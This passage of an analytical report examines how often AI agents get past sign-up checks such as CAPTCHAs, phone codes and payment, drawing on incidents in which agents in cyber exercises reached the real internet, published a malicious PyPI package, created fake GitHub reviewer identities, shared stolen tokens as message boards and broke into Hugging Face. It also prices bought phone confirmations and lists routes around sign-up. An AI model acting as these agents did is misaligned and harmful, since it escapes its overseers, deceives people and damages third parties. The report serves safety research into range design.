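The checks that services use are often much weaker. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and tested the same seven agents. Six completed all their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's public directory of bots, so the block probably relied on the agent identifying itself. Paid products may do better, but the companies with the most data on them have a financial interest in selling them.

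Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five invisible detectors, each over 150 bot sessions. The detectors caught between 33% and 87% of the bots, and Roundtable's own product caught the most. Only a third of the bots were AI agents and the rest were simple scripts and browser automation tools, so the figures aren't detection rates for agents. Roundtable did not test how often the detectors mistook people for bots.

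hCaptcha (2026), which sells a competing product, reports that attacks on its customers' sites regularly fall by 70–90% after they install it. It gives no method, and attack volume is a different quantity from a pass rate. An attacker who gives up and moves to an easier site lowers the volume without having failed a single puzzle. The two sellers also contradict each other. hCaptcha describes its puzzles as robust against current models, whereas Roundtable found that most agents easily solved them when they tried. Ousat and colleagues, who have no product to sell, found something in between, with the answer depending on the difficulty setting.

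False alarms are a large part of why services block fewer agents than detectors can catch in studies. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sign-ups come from agents, and that a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of people. It would stop 95 agents and 198 real customers. A company that wants new customers will probably let more agents through to avoid turning away so many people, so the real pass rate for agents can be high even if good detection is technically possible.

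### What a phone code costs

No study has sent a large number of agents through real phone checks and counted how many got past, but there is good evidence on the price of passing them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) studies a market in which sellers receive confirmation texts on customers' behalf. It introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) to track that market's prices.

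According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. A program collects each selected seller's prices and stock for every combination of platform and country. The index averages the prices, giving more weight to sellers with more stock. At its launch in July 2024, it covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions. The methodology mentions five sellers in the price index, while the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports four at any one time, with others in reserve.

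Prices over the year to July 2025 varied far more by country than by platform.

| Average price of one phone confirmation | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Japan | 4.93 |
| Australia | 3.24 |
| United States | 0.26 |
| United Kingdom | 0.10 |
| Russia | 0.08 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | 1.02 |
| Telegram, all countries | 0.89 |
| Amazon, all countries | 0.12 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn, all countries | 0.11 |
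| X and Instagram, all countries | 0.10 |

The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Numbers for Telegram and WhatsApp are expensive partly because other users can see which country they come from, so buyers need numbers from a particular place. In the month before national elections, average prices rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Sellers hold some of their largest stocks for Discord, the chat service from the earlier example.

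In The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, called the costs "absolutely trivial." The listed price understates the cost, because many purchases fail. The researchers succeeded in confirming US Facebook accounts 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. If failed purchases cost as much as successful ones, an average US price of $0.26 becomes about $1.24 per working account at the 21% rate and $0.29 at 90%.

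Fifty Discord accounts need fifty phone numbers, which would then cost roughly $14 to $62 at average US prices. That might deter a teenager who wants to annoy a chat room, but not an organised spammer. A range that models the phone check as impassable would therefore misrepresent what any well-funded attacker can do.

The 26-cent figure does not show that agents can pass phone checks at that price, because the buyers in this market are mostly people with a means of payment and some experience. An agent would need money, a way to spend it and a willingness to break the platform's rules, none of which the index measures. A command channel may need only one or two accounts, so whether the agent can pay at all matters much more than the price.

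### Identity and payment

A measured rate would be most useful for identity checks, since AISI's models failed even a simple simulated one in early 2025, but none of the live studies above included one. A remote check usually has to establish that the document is genuine, that the face in the selfie matches it, and that a live person is in front of the camera. A forged document and a synthetic face would have to pass all three tests, so a laboratory's error rate for one of them, such as spotting generated faces, would not be a pass rate for the whole check.

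The indirect evidence is about people who avoid the check. *SecuritySnack*, from the security company DomainTools, describes websites that advertise ready-made accounts, including TikTok accounts labelled as having completed China's real-name registration. The advertisements don't prove that the accounts work or that the label is true. If the label is true, the check worked as designed on whoever registered, and then someone else got the account. Ari Juels described this weakness in systems that tie accounts to documents.

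Identity rules haven't stopped the sale of phone confirmations, but they have probably made them much more expensive. A confirmation in Japan costs nearly fifty times as much as one in Britain, partly because Japan requires photo identification for SIM cards.

A card payment normally requires the card number, expiry date and security code. The bank that issued the card then approves or declines the payment, and may ask the cardholder to confirm it in an app or with a code. Opening a bank account requires an identity check because anti-money-laundering laws oblige banks to know who their customers are. Cloud providers usually require a card or other payment method before a customer can start a machine. They often confirm a phone number too, and may limit what a new account can rent.

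COTSI's list of platforms includes Amazon Web Services, online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, so phone codes for them are on sale. Opening such an account takes more than a phone code, so the price of a code is not the full price of a bank account or a rented server. DomainTools also found sellers advertising complete cloud accounts.

There is no published pass rate for agents at any of these payment checks. A single rate might not be very informative, because an agent whose user has given it a working card will probably pass most of them, as a person would, while an agent with no funds and no card will fail nearly all of them.

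### What one service's records show

Services rarely publish what happens on their sign-up pages. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which programmers install Python software, is an exception. Anyone can register and publish a package there, which attracts people who want to spread spam or malicious code.

PyPI requires new users to confirm an email address. PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) lists further measures: a CAPTCHA, rate limits, changes to how users set up two-factor login, and a block on email providers that offer throwaway addresses. Blocking those providers had been among the most effective measures, but it didn't help against a campaign with over 160 projects that registered its accounts with Microsoft's Outlook and Hotmail addresses, which millions of ordinary people use. PyPI responded by barring new registrations from those domains, which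 also kept legitimate users from signing up with them.

A year later, the same thing happened with another large email provider. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes a campaign that created over 250 accounts and 1,500 projects. The first account appeared on 9 June 2025, with a confirmed email address and two-factor login. On 11 June, 46 more followed within about three hours, or one every four minutes. PyPI later disabled the accounts, removed the projects and blocked the domain.

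Over 250 accounts had therefore passed email confirmation, and the rate limits PyPI described in 2024 did not prevent dozens of registrations in an afternoon. PyPI doesn't report how many attempts failed, so these figures don't give a pass rate and may make the barriers look weaker than they are. The records also don't show whether AI agents, ordinary scripts or people filled in the forms.

The episode is a better guide to what happens after sign-up. All of the accounts existed for a while and then were gone, so a channel that relied on them would have worked at first and failed later. A pass rate at the sign-up page doesn't measure that later failure. Email confirmation can lapse too. In August, PyPI (2025) reported that it had withdrawn the confirmed status of over 1,800 addresses since early June because their domains were expiring and a new domain owner could have taken over the accounts.

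Sometimes a service closes sign-ups to everyone. Phylum's *PyPI New Account Suspension Pauses Attacks* describes a weekend before 2025 when PyPI stopped all new registrations for about 30 hours. Bitdefender quotes PyPI's explanation that the volume of malicious users and projects had "outpaced our ability to respond to it in a timely fashion", with several administrators on leave. *PyPI Halts Sign-Ups Amid Surge of Malicious Package Uploads Targeting Developers* reports what appears to be another suspension, after someone uploaded many malicious packages. During a suspension the pass rate is zero, however capable the agent. A range with a fixed pass rate would not reproduce these periods, though they seem to be short and rare.

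### Current estimates

The table gives the most useful figure for each barrier. Only the CAPTCHA rows come close to a pass rate for agents.

| Barrier | Best current estimate | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA puzzle, simulated | 35–90% for five leading models (Song and colleagues); 49–69% for three commercial models (Zhang and colleagues) | June and September 2026 | Imitation puzzles; large differences by type; newer models now exist |
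| CAPTCHA puzzle, real | 28–60% per trial (Roundtable) | Undated; 2025 models | From a seller; 75 trials on a demonstration page |
| CAPTCHA puzzle, paid solving | $0.10–$5.00 per thousand, across all types of check (Ousat and colleagues) | July 2026 | People bought the solutions, not agents |
| Score-based check | One of six agents passed consistently (Ousat and colleagues); 10 of 16 set-ups passed (Fayolle and colleagues) | June and July 2026 | Depends heavily on browser and network |
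| Abuse detection | Free filter fully blocked one of seven agents; a research classifier identified nearly all (Wang and colleagues) | May 2026 | Few agents and people; no data on later suspensions |
| Email confirmation | No pass rate; over 250 accounts passed in one campaign (PyPI) | June 2025 | Failed attempts unknown; may not involve AI |
| Rate limit | No pass rate; 46 accounts in about three hours (PyPI) | June 2025 | One service; the limit itself is unknown |
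| Phone code | $0.08–$4.93 by country; 21% to over 90% of test purchases worked (University of Cambridge) | July 2024 to July 2025 | Measures a market for people, not agents' success |
| Identity check | 0% on AISI's simulated check; no live rate | April 2025 | Old models; simple check |
| Payment | No pass rate | None | Depends on whether the agent has a means of payment |

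## What happened when agents in ranges met the real checks?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents in their cybersecurity exercises had opened accounts on real websites. Neither organisation had set out to test sign-up barriers, but the agents worked for many hours and left long records of what they tried. Unlike the benchmarks, these records show what an agent does after a real service turns it away.

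Both cases mainly involve Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In both, the agent had to find a piece of hidden information (the flag) on a simulated network, an exercise known as "capture the flag".

### Mythos 5 and the Python registry

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise that an outside company, Irregular, built around a fictional business. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable.

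Inside the range, the model found instructions for the business's developers to install a particular package from PyPI, but no package of that name existed. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name, which required a PyPI account, and wait for the fictional business to install it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a longer assessment with a timeline that numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1,881.

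| Actions | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet with login details found in the exercise |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number and, briefly, for money |
| 560–1395 | No event marked |
| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which real machines installed |
| 1456–1560 | Collected login details and used them on a real company |
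| 1685–1881 | Worked on a second malicious package until the session timed out |

Each barrier led the model to another. It needed an email address for PyPI, a phone number to get the email address and, after failing to find a free number, money to buy one. It tried and failed to use credentials for payment processors and to find cryptocurrency. It also entered a test card number on a real page for a one-dollar payment. Eventually it went back to looking for an email address, found a free provider that PyPI had not blocked, and registered.

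The timeline doesn't show what the model did in the 835 actions between 560 and 1395, 44% of the session. Anthropic reports that the model spent most of the session trying to get its package onto PyPI, so the search for an email address probably continued into this period. The model may also have spent part of this period writing the package or working on the exercise.

How long the barriers delayed the agent depends on which actions are counted. The part of the session marked as a search for email, phone and money took about 475 actions, or a quarter of the total. Counting everything from the first email attempt to publication gives about 1,310 actions, or 70%. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If all actions took about equally long, the barriers delayed this agent by between 2.5 and about 24 hours. A person who already had a mailbox could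 have registered in minutes.

The checks may not have caused all of that delay, because the model repeatedly and wrongly stated in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. At action 233 it considered whether there were simulated text-message services, and at action 396 whether a payment processor would have a button for pretending to pay. It was looking for shortcuts that only an exercise might contain. An agent that recognised the real internet might have wasted less time, or it might have given up the plan, as the model mostly did in replays when told plainly that the site was real.

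The model tried and failed to pass the phone and payment checks, then got around them by using an email provider missing from PyPI's blocklist. Unlike the large email services behind the spam campaigns of 2024 and 2025, this provider offered disposable addresses, which PyPI tries to exclude.

PyPI's registration page also had bot protection, which the model noticed at action 81. The model later registered an account, but Anthropic doesn't report how many times the protection blocked it first.

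Anthropic's account of the run mentions no identity check. When researchers replayed the run up to action 81 and asked the model why it was going ahead, it said in one answer that it would abort if it met genuine-looking identity verification. The run never tested this, and a stated intention is weak evidence of what the model would have done several hundred actions later.

### After the package went online

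PyPI's automated security systems removed the package about an hour after it was published. By then, 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malicious code. One firm's scanner leaked login details to the model, which used them to enter the firm's live database.

An hour was therefore long enough to do damage, even though the control worked as designed. It would also be long enough to pass instructions to another agent, but not to direct a group of agents for a week. Anthropic's first report mentions that the package was removed, but not whether the account was. The model was still preparing another package when its session ended, so the run doesn't show whether PyPI would have let it publish again.

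The episode is less informative about how hard it is to get a command channel. At actions 58 to 60, before it settled on PyPI, the model considered public sites where visitors can post text. It reasoned that two machines in the exercise could exchange data through such a site, and found at least one that worked. If it had only needed to pass messages, it might have been able to within about 30 actions of reaching the internet.

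The later delay of up to 1,310 actions came from needing an account on PyPI. The model couldn't use another service because the fictional business's instructions named PyPI. Agents that only need to communicate can usually choose among services. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to coordinate with other agents.

### Fake identities on GitHub

AISI, by contrast, had given its agents internet access on purpose. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it compared an existing range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post that summarises AISI's technical report, describes the two as versions of a range called Doing Life. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. The instructions listed the networks in scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

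AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs. This figure measures how often the agent did something AISI had not authorised, whether or not a sign-up barrier stood in the way, so it isn't a pass rate for those barriers. The runs weren't independent, and most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent following a single line of activity. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the intended way into the range seem forbidden, which probably pushed agents to look elsewhere.

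The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to a diagram from the technical report reproduced on programmer Simon Willison's blog. The agent searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise, found an unrelated project and mistook it for part of the range. It then tried to slip malicious code into the project, for which it needed a GitHub account.

The agent's notes record how it got a working GitHub account. Software that runs agents for many hours periodically has the model summarise its work, and the model continues from the summary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of these summaries from shortly before the agent submitted its code. GitHub had instantly suspended the first two accounts. The third worked and was still active when the agent checked it. In the notes, the agent attributes the suspensions to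 the type of email address used, but this is its guess, not an explanation from GitHub.

The agent later opened at least one more account. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report on an account that posed as another person and endorsed the malicious code. The agent timed one of its comments to look like independent feedback. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the agent created multiple GitHub accounts despite measures to detect bots. The summary predates the false reviewer's account, so it can't show how many attempts the agent needed to open it.

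GitHub's automated defences therefore acted quickly in two cases but missed others. Chaos Labs reports that, in a separate run, Mythos 5 created 145 repositories, 33 software releases and four organisations on GitHub, which GitHub's limits evidently allowed. AISI later notified GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind, so GitHub's own systems had not removed everything.

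The difference from PyPI's one-hour removal may arise because scanners are built to find code that collects login details, whereas a comment endorsing a code change looks like thousands of others. Messages between agents would usually look more like comments than like malware, so a channel on a public site would probably last longer than an hour.

The attack on the project failed because a maintainer refused the code and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. This is reassuring about attacks on software projects, but it is little evidence about command channels, because two agents exchanging notes in their own repository don't need a maintainer's approval.

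### One account, several agents

AISI had put its agents on isolated machines, but they could all access the public internet. In one run, Mythos 5 left a GitHub access token, which lets software use an account without its password, on a public page. According to Chaos Labs, agents in other runs found the token, took control of the account and began using a shared repository as a message board.

AISI's summary suggests the sharing was at least partly intentional. An agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. This was a working command channel, although AISI doesn't report that it helped any of them find the flag.

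OpenAI (2026) confirms that its model GPT-5.6 Sol used a token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed, while trying to find out whether a machine inside the range was regularly checking GitHub for updates. Sol also attempted account recovery and tried to get around request limits.

Sol then registered accounts with outside network service providers and used one of them to make a server on its test machine reachable from the internet. OpenAI doesn't say how many providers accepted or refused it, or what checks they applied. The registrations show that a second model could open accounts on real services, but the only barrier may have been an email form. Sol's server did not achieve its purpose, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted it in the intended way.

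The sign-up checks had no effect on the agents that reused the GitHub account. Suppose that 43 agents each make one attempt to register, with a 5% chance of success. On average, about two would get an account. But if the agents can share accounts, one success could give all 43 access, and the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁴³, or about 89%. This calculation assumes that every agent tries and that the attempts are independent, neither of which was true in AISI's runs, but it shows why a pass rate for one agent can greatly understate how many agents gain access.

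If GitHub suspends a shared account, every agent loses access at once. Anyone else who finds a public token can also read or change the messages. Fifty separate accounts would be harder to obtain but also harder to shut down.

AISI's set-up probably made it unusually easy for the agents to find each other. They worked on the same challenge at around the same time, many were copies of one model, and they had the same reasons to search GitHub for the same words. Unrelated agents on the internet would have less in common, but copies of an agent working for one operator might have just as much.

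### Barriers as a reason to give up

The live cases leave out agents that met a barrier and quit. Järviniemi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about these agents. They wrote 100 scenarios resembling the July incident and tested eight models in a fully simulated environment. Another AI model generated the response to each action, so any sign-up barriers were simulated too.

The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the reasons given by models that refrained.

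| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
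| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their stated reasons differ. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be impractical, so it might try more often without the obstacles. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was outside its task or would hurt people, so easier sign-up might make little difference. In one run that stopped short of delivery, Mythos 5 failed to get an email account and described its route to a GitHub account as "captcha-dead".

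The practical barriers weren't all sign-up checks, and the researchers don't give a separate figure for CAPTCHAs or phone codes. They took the reasons from the models' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. They call the breakdown indicative because many runs contained a mixture of reasons. Some models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, which could explain part of their restraint.

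Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. Many runs may have ended before such an attempt because of the limit on how much text the model could handle, which 153 of the 200 runs reached before their planned end. The drop therefore doesn't show that later barriers stopped most of the agents that got an identity.

### Why these cases don't give a pass rate

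Neither case has a full count of failed attempts. For PyPI, we know of one account and an unknown number of refusals from "many" email providers. For GitHub, one of three accounts worked, according to the agent's notes. Even if those were independent attempts under the same conditions, the result would be consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

The attempts weren't independent either. The agent changed its approach after each suspension, so its chance of success probably rose. It also had a reason to stop once it had a working account, and an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds will always end with a success, however many attempts it needs.

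The way the cases were found adds to the problem, because Anthropic was looking for internet access that led to serious harm, not for failed registrations. An agent that reached a sign-up page, failed its CAPTCHA and went back to the exercise would not have counted as an incident. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 runs and later broadened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review by a Claude model. The search found four incidents in total, including the one at PyPI.

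Suppose 100 agents try to register on real services, five succeed, and all five cause harm. Investigators who look only for harm will find just those five, all of which passed the checks. From those cases alone, they might conclude that the checks were useless, even though the checks stopped 95% of the agents.

Dividing the incidents by the 481 million transcripts would be just as misleading in the other direction, because most of those transcripts aren't failed attempts to open an account. They came from settings in which the agent had no reason to open one and often had no internet connection.

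Both organisations ran the models without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Anthropic tested the filters of its generally available model, Claude Fable 5, on the PyPI run and two of its other incidents, and found that they would have blocked all three. Ordinary users' agents would therefore be less likely to attempt these attacks. But the filters don't change PyPI's blocklist or GitHub's abuse detection. They mainly affect how often agents try to get past such checks, not the pass rate, which measures how often those attempts succeed. An agent that registers for a harmless-looking purpose might not trigger a cyber filter.

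Mythos 5 may also be unusually persistent. Anthropic describes it as an apparent outlier on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning, and newer Claude models took harmful actions less often in simulated versions of the PyPI run. A less reckless model might have stopped at the first request for a phone number and so created fewer accounts, even though the phone check was no harder to pass.

Both agents were trying to find a flag, not to direct other agents, and they wanted accounts so that they could publish software or win a stranger's trust. In some ways this is more demanding than using a message board to send commands, because the agent needs a specific service or a believable identity. In other ways it is less demanding, since the PyPI account had to work only long enough to publish a package, whereas someone directing many agents would want a channel that lasts for weeks and carries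 regular traffic.

Even so, one success is enough to show that an agent can get past a barrier. Mythos 5 opened accounts without human help on two large services that try to keep bots out, so a range that makes those services impossible to join is unrealistic. But giving every agent an account immediately would make joining too easy, since the same model had two GitHub accounts suspended and spent hundreds of actions on its search at PyPI. There is not enough evidence in these cases to estimate where a typical agent falls between those extremes.

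The existing records could narrow this down. Anthropic has released the PyPI transcript, so researchers could count the email providers that refused the model and note why each did. AISI's records are more valuable because they include runs in which nothing went wrong. Chaos Labs reports that AISI reviewed all 122 runs, containing 212,840 messages. Counting every attempted registration in those messages would give a first measure of how often agents in a range get past live barriers, although only for a few services and with the models' safeguards switched off.

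## Which command channels need no new account, or no human behind it?

Signing up for an account is only one route to a command channel, so even an exact pass rate for sign-up pages would leave out the others. The table lists four other routes that exist on the real internet but are missing from many ranges. Their absence can make channels look harder to get than they are.

| Route | What the agent avoids | What can still stop it |
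|---|---|---|
| Existing account, taken over or reached with exposed login details | Every check at sign-up | The owner or the service cancels the login details |
| Service that needs no registration | Having an account at all | Rate limits, deleted messages or network filters |
| Help from a person who holds an account | Passing the checks itself | The person refuses or withdraws access |
| Service that accepts agents | Passing as human | The service's rules and prices, or a link to a known owner |

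### Other people's accounts

MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques lists creating and cultivating accounts ("Establish Accounts") separately from taking over accounts that belong to someone else ("Compromise Accounts"). *Compromise Accounts* (2020) explains that an existing account may come with the trust of people who know its owner. Two agents exchanging instructions have little use for that trust, but they benefit from the owner having already confirmed an email address or phone number.

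Human attackers run command channels through both new and compromised accounts. MITRE lists one campaign in which the hacking group OilRig created new Microsoft email accounts as part of its command system, and another in which intruders used compromised Google Workspace accounts. MITRE collects examples without counting them, so its catalogue doesn't show which kind of account is more common.

There are plenty of exposed login details to find. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.6 million new secrets (passwords, keys or tokens that let software use a service) in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, over 64% still worked when it retested them in January 2026, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier.

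GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Many secrets also give access to systems poorly suited to passing messages, such as a database that only accepts requests from inside a company. But if one in a thousand of the 2025 secrets worked and gave access to somewhere agents could leave messages, there would be over 28,000 such secrets.

Figures on stolen passwords are harder to interpret. Cloudflare (2026), which handles traffic for many websites, reports that 63% of logins over three months used credentials already compromised elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* gives 46% for human login attempts only. Both figures could be right, since bots make 94% of login attempts. Neither figure measures the share of logins made by intruders, because many people keep using a password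 after it has leaked.

Attackers also steal the tokens that keep users logged in. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* describes intruders collecting long-lived tokens to get into companies' online services. Someone with such a token may not need to log in, let alone create an account. AI can speed up the theft. According to Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*, Google observed a presumed attacker use an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and start a mass credential-theft campaign in under six hours. A person started that campaign, so it is evidence of what agents can do under direction rather than of what they choose to do.

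### Ordinary web services as command channels

Malware often receives its commands through websites that ordinary people use. Recorded Future's *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* analysed over 400 malware families (groups of closely related malicious programs). A quarter of them abused legitimate internet services, and 68.5% of those, or about 17% of all the families, abused more than one. Cloud storage was the most common choice, followed by messaging apps.

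These figures date from 2023 and include uses other than commands, such as storing stolen data. Recorded Future (2023) expected the practice to grow but warned that a lack of comparable reports made the trend hard to measure. Its later reports give no new percentage, but its *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* describes attackers' continued preference for trusted platforms. For example, self-spreading programs moved between software developers' accounts and stored what they stole in public repositories.

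State-backed groups do the same. Cloudflare describes a Chinese group that put encrypted commands in calendar entries and a North Korean group that used GitHub for hidden commands. Such traffic is hard to block because a company's own staff use the same services.

Phishing kits are ready-made packages that criminals use to set up fake login pages. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) found that 314 of 732 live kits (42.9%) could report stolen data through bots on a popular messaging app. The share was only 10% in a second collection of 589 kits, so it depends heavily on where researchers collect the kits. According to the study, criminals can create new identities for these bots automatically at almost no cost. Each bot still belongs to someone's account, but one sign-up may supply many bots.

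Most of this evidence shows where commands travel, not how the attackers got their accounts, so we can't use it to estimate what share of channels avoid sign-up. Some services need no account, such as public "paste" sites, where visitors post text for others to read. Cloudflare reports that a Russian group used these sites to direct infected machines to their current command server.

Many relays, which pass traffic between two machines and hide where it is going, are also free to use without registration. In *The Invisible Ink of the Android Malware World*, Umayya, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) searched about 3.6 million malicious Android apps for code that connects to such relays and flagged 288,000 of them, or 8%. The flagged share rose from 0.30% of apps from 2012 to 50% of those from 2025.

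The rise is probably real, but the 50% figure is less certain, because the collection had only 2,454 malicious apps from 2025, against hundreds of thousands in most earlier years, and an app can contain relay code without using it. Umayya and colleagues ran a sample of the flagged apps on real phones and could confirm a relay at 59 of the 19,308 internet addresses the apps contacted. A relay also stores nothing, so two agents that are never online at the same time would still need somewhere to leave their messages.

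*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that an intruder's command traffic gets through at a small or medium-sized company about 90% of the time, with a plausible range of 80% to 100%, because such companies seldom restrict outgoing web traffic. A closed range, in contrast, is built to let no traffic out. The 90% figure is a judgement, not a measurement, and it leaves out the work of getting an account.

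### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used several of these routes within a few days. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal server that kept copies of public packages.

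That server became the first channel. In May, an agent in training couldn't get a file it needed and left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, every agent had the same login to the server for fetching packages. The agents therefore built a message board without registering or breaking in. A designer listing the range's communication services would probably have left out a package server.

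Agents kept communicating after this channel was closed. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights on the server. The company took the server offline and removed the shared login from new runs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had found another way to leave notes on an internal package server. By 20 July, staff had to disable 311 repositories that agents were using for messages.

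Agents then exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and looked for answers to their tasks on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one found login details for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It checked that the accounts could publish to the site and posted the details on the message board. One agent's discovery thus gave agents in other runs access to the accounts, as with the shared GitHub account in AISI's ranges.

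Over the next three days, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and ran commands on 41 of its machines. They controlled those machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face, where the machines collected commands and returned results. Each machine checked for new commands every five seconds, and OpenAI mentions no rate limit that interfered.

OpenAI also says in its statement that the agents used exposed login details to reach four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and a place to prepare files, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. They faced no sign-up checks because all four accounts already existed. They also used several public web tools, including sites for pasting code, without taking over any accounts there.

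The technical report makes the count of four a little less certain. It describes a relay that ran on a customer's application at a cloud company, which an agent broke into and which required no login. If this is the relay in the earlier statement, the agents reached one of the four through an unprotected application, instead of or in addition to using exposed login details, and didn't sign up in either case.

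Hugging Face's account of the same events, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* puts the activity at roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Cyber Daily quotes Hugging Face's description of "self-migrating command-and-control staged on public services", which suggests that the channel moved from one service to another by itself. An agent that can do this will not lose its channel when a single account is suspended.

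But the owner of a borrowed account can take it back. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and replaced at least two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it about them on 20 July. The account that stored the agents' data was in use from 9 to 13 July, much longer than the hour that Mythos 5's package lasted on PyPI, but still short for anyone who wants a channel that works for months.

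The agents had unusual reasons to search so hard. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could work longer were more likely to join the board. The agents also ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later tested its models with the instructions and software it gives to customers, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

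The exposed login details were on the internet for anyone to find. The hardest part of the incident was getting out of the closed network, which an agent with ordinary internet access would not have needed to do. Even a perfect copy of Hugging Face's sign-up page in the range would not have shown how these agents got in.

### Help from a person

The simplest way for an agent to get an account is from its operator, as GitHub's rules for machine accounts allow. People also add their own agents to the shared message board on Hugging Face. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that collaboration between agents was an industry trend and that he was "not so surprised" by what OpenAI's agents had done.

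Someone other than the agent's operator can supply the account. MITRE's entry on compromised accounts includes paying employees, suppliers or business partners for access. An agent with money could in principle do the same, or persuade someone to help for free. No published study measures how often agents get accounts this way.

How much sign-up barriers matter therefore depends on who wants the channel. If a criminal group is directing the agents, its members can open the accounts, and the barriers add only a little time and perhaps a few dollars for phone codes. The barriers matter much more when agents act without their operator's knowledge, because nobody will solve the CAPTCHA for them. A range that hands out ready-made accounts therefore models a criminal group's agents fairly well, but it is a poor model of agents acting alone.

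### Services that accept agents

Even when an agent announces itself, most websites still treat it like any other bot. In September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published a letter in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. Its sender claimed to be an autonomous Claude agent with a server, $4.75 in cryptocurrency and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. The sender said its rules forbade it to use its operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human when sincerely asked.

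The sender reported that no identity check had stopped it in twenty hours, because other barriers always came first. Several services blocked it with CAPTCHAs. Others rejected its network address or deleted its post because its account was too new, and payment companies took too long to release money. It got a working email address without signing up with a provider, so the mailbox that most sign-up forms require doesn't always depend on an account.

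A service open to AI agents can still exclude those without money. One marketplace built for agents let the sender in without an identity check, but the only task there that would pay in time required a stake of $13.27, which the sender couldn't afford, for a prize of $10.50.

The letter is a single, unverified account. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an agent, Schneier replied "Possibly", adding that both letters he had received read like AI writing. The barriers the letter lists are plausible whoever wrote it, but it can't show what an agent managed without help.

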